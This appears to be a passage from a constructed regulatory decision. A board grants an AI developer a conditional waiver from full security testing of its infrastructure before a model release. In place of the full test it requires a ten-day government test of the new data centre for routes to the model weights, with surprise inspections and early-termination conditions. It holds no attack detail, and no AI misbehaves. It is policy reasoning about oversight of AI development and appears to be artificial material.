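The board can instead consider the test in section 50.12, which looks for special circumstances. One such circumstance is that applying a rule is not necessary to achieve its purpose. That may be true of retesting the office network if it has not changed since last year's testers attacked it. The developer's three clean years help here because they are evidence about equipment that is still in use. The record is not itself a special circumstance, and neither is the delay, which the legislature expected and every rival faces.

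Nobody independent has tested the new data centre, however, so the board offers a ten-day test by a government team. The test covers the data centre, every connection to it from the office network, and a sample of the old defences to confirm that they are unchanged. The developer must show that this test would be as likely as the full one to find a route to the weights. A security-cleared advocate reads the file and can object while the test is under way, so the objection period adds no delay.

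The inspectors who know the developer recommend accepting the offer, and the board, whose members have no dealings with the developer, agrees. The waiver covers this release only and ends early if the developer moves the weights, suffers a break-in or reports an incident late. The developer is still subject to surprise inspections while the waiver lasts. The board will publish its reasons within 60 days but leave out the network plans. A rival with unchanged, recently tested equipment could get the same terms.

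If the team finds a way to access the weights, the developer must close it and the testers must try again before the release. If no government team is available, the board refuses the waiver and the developer takes the full test.
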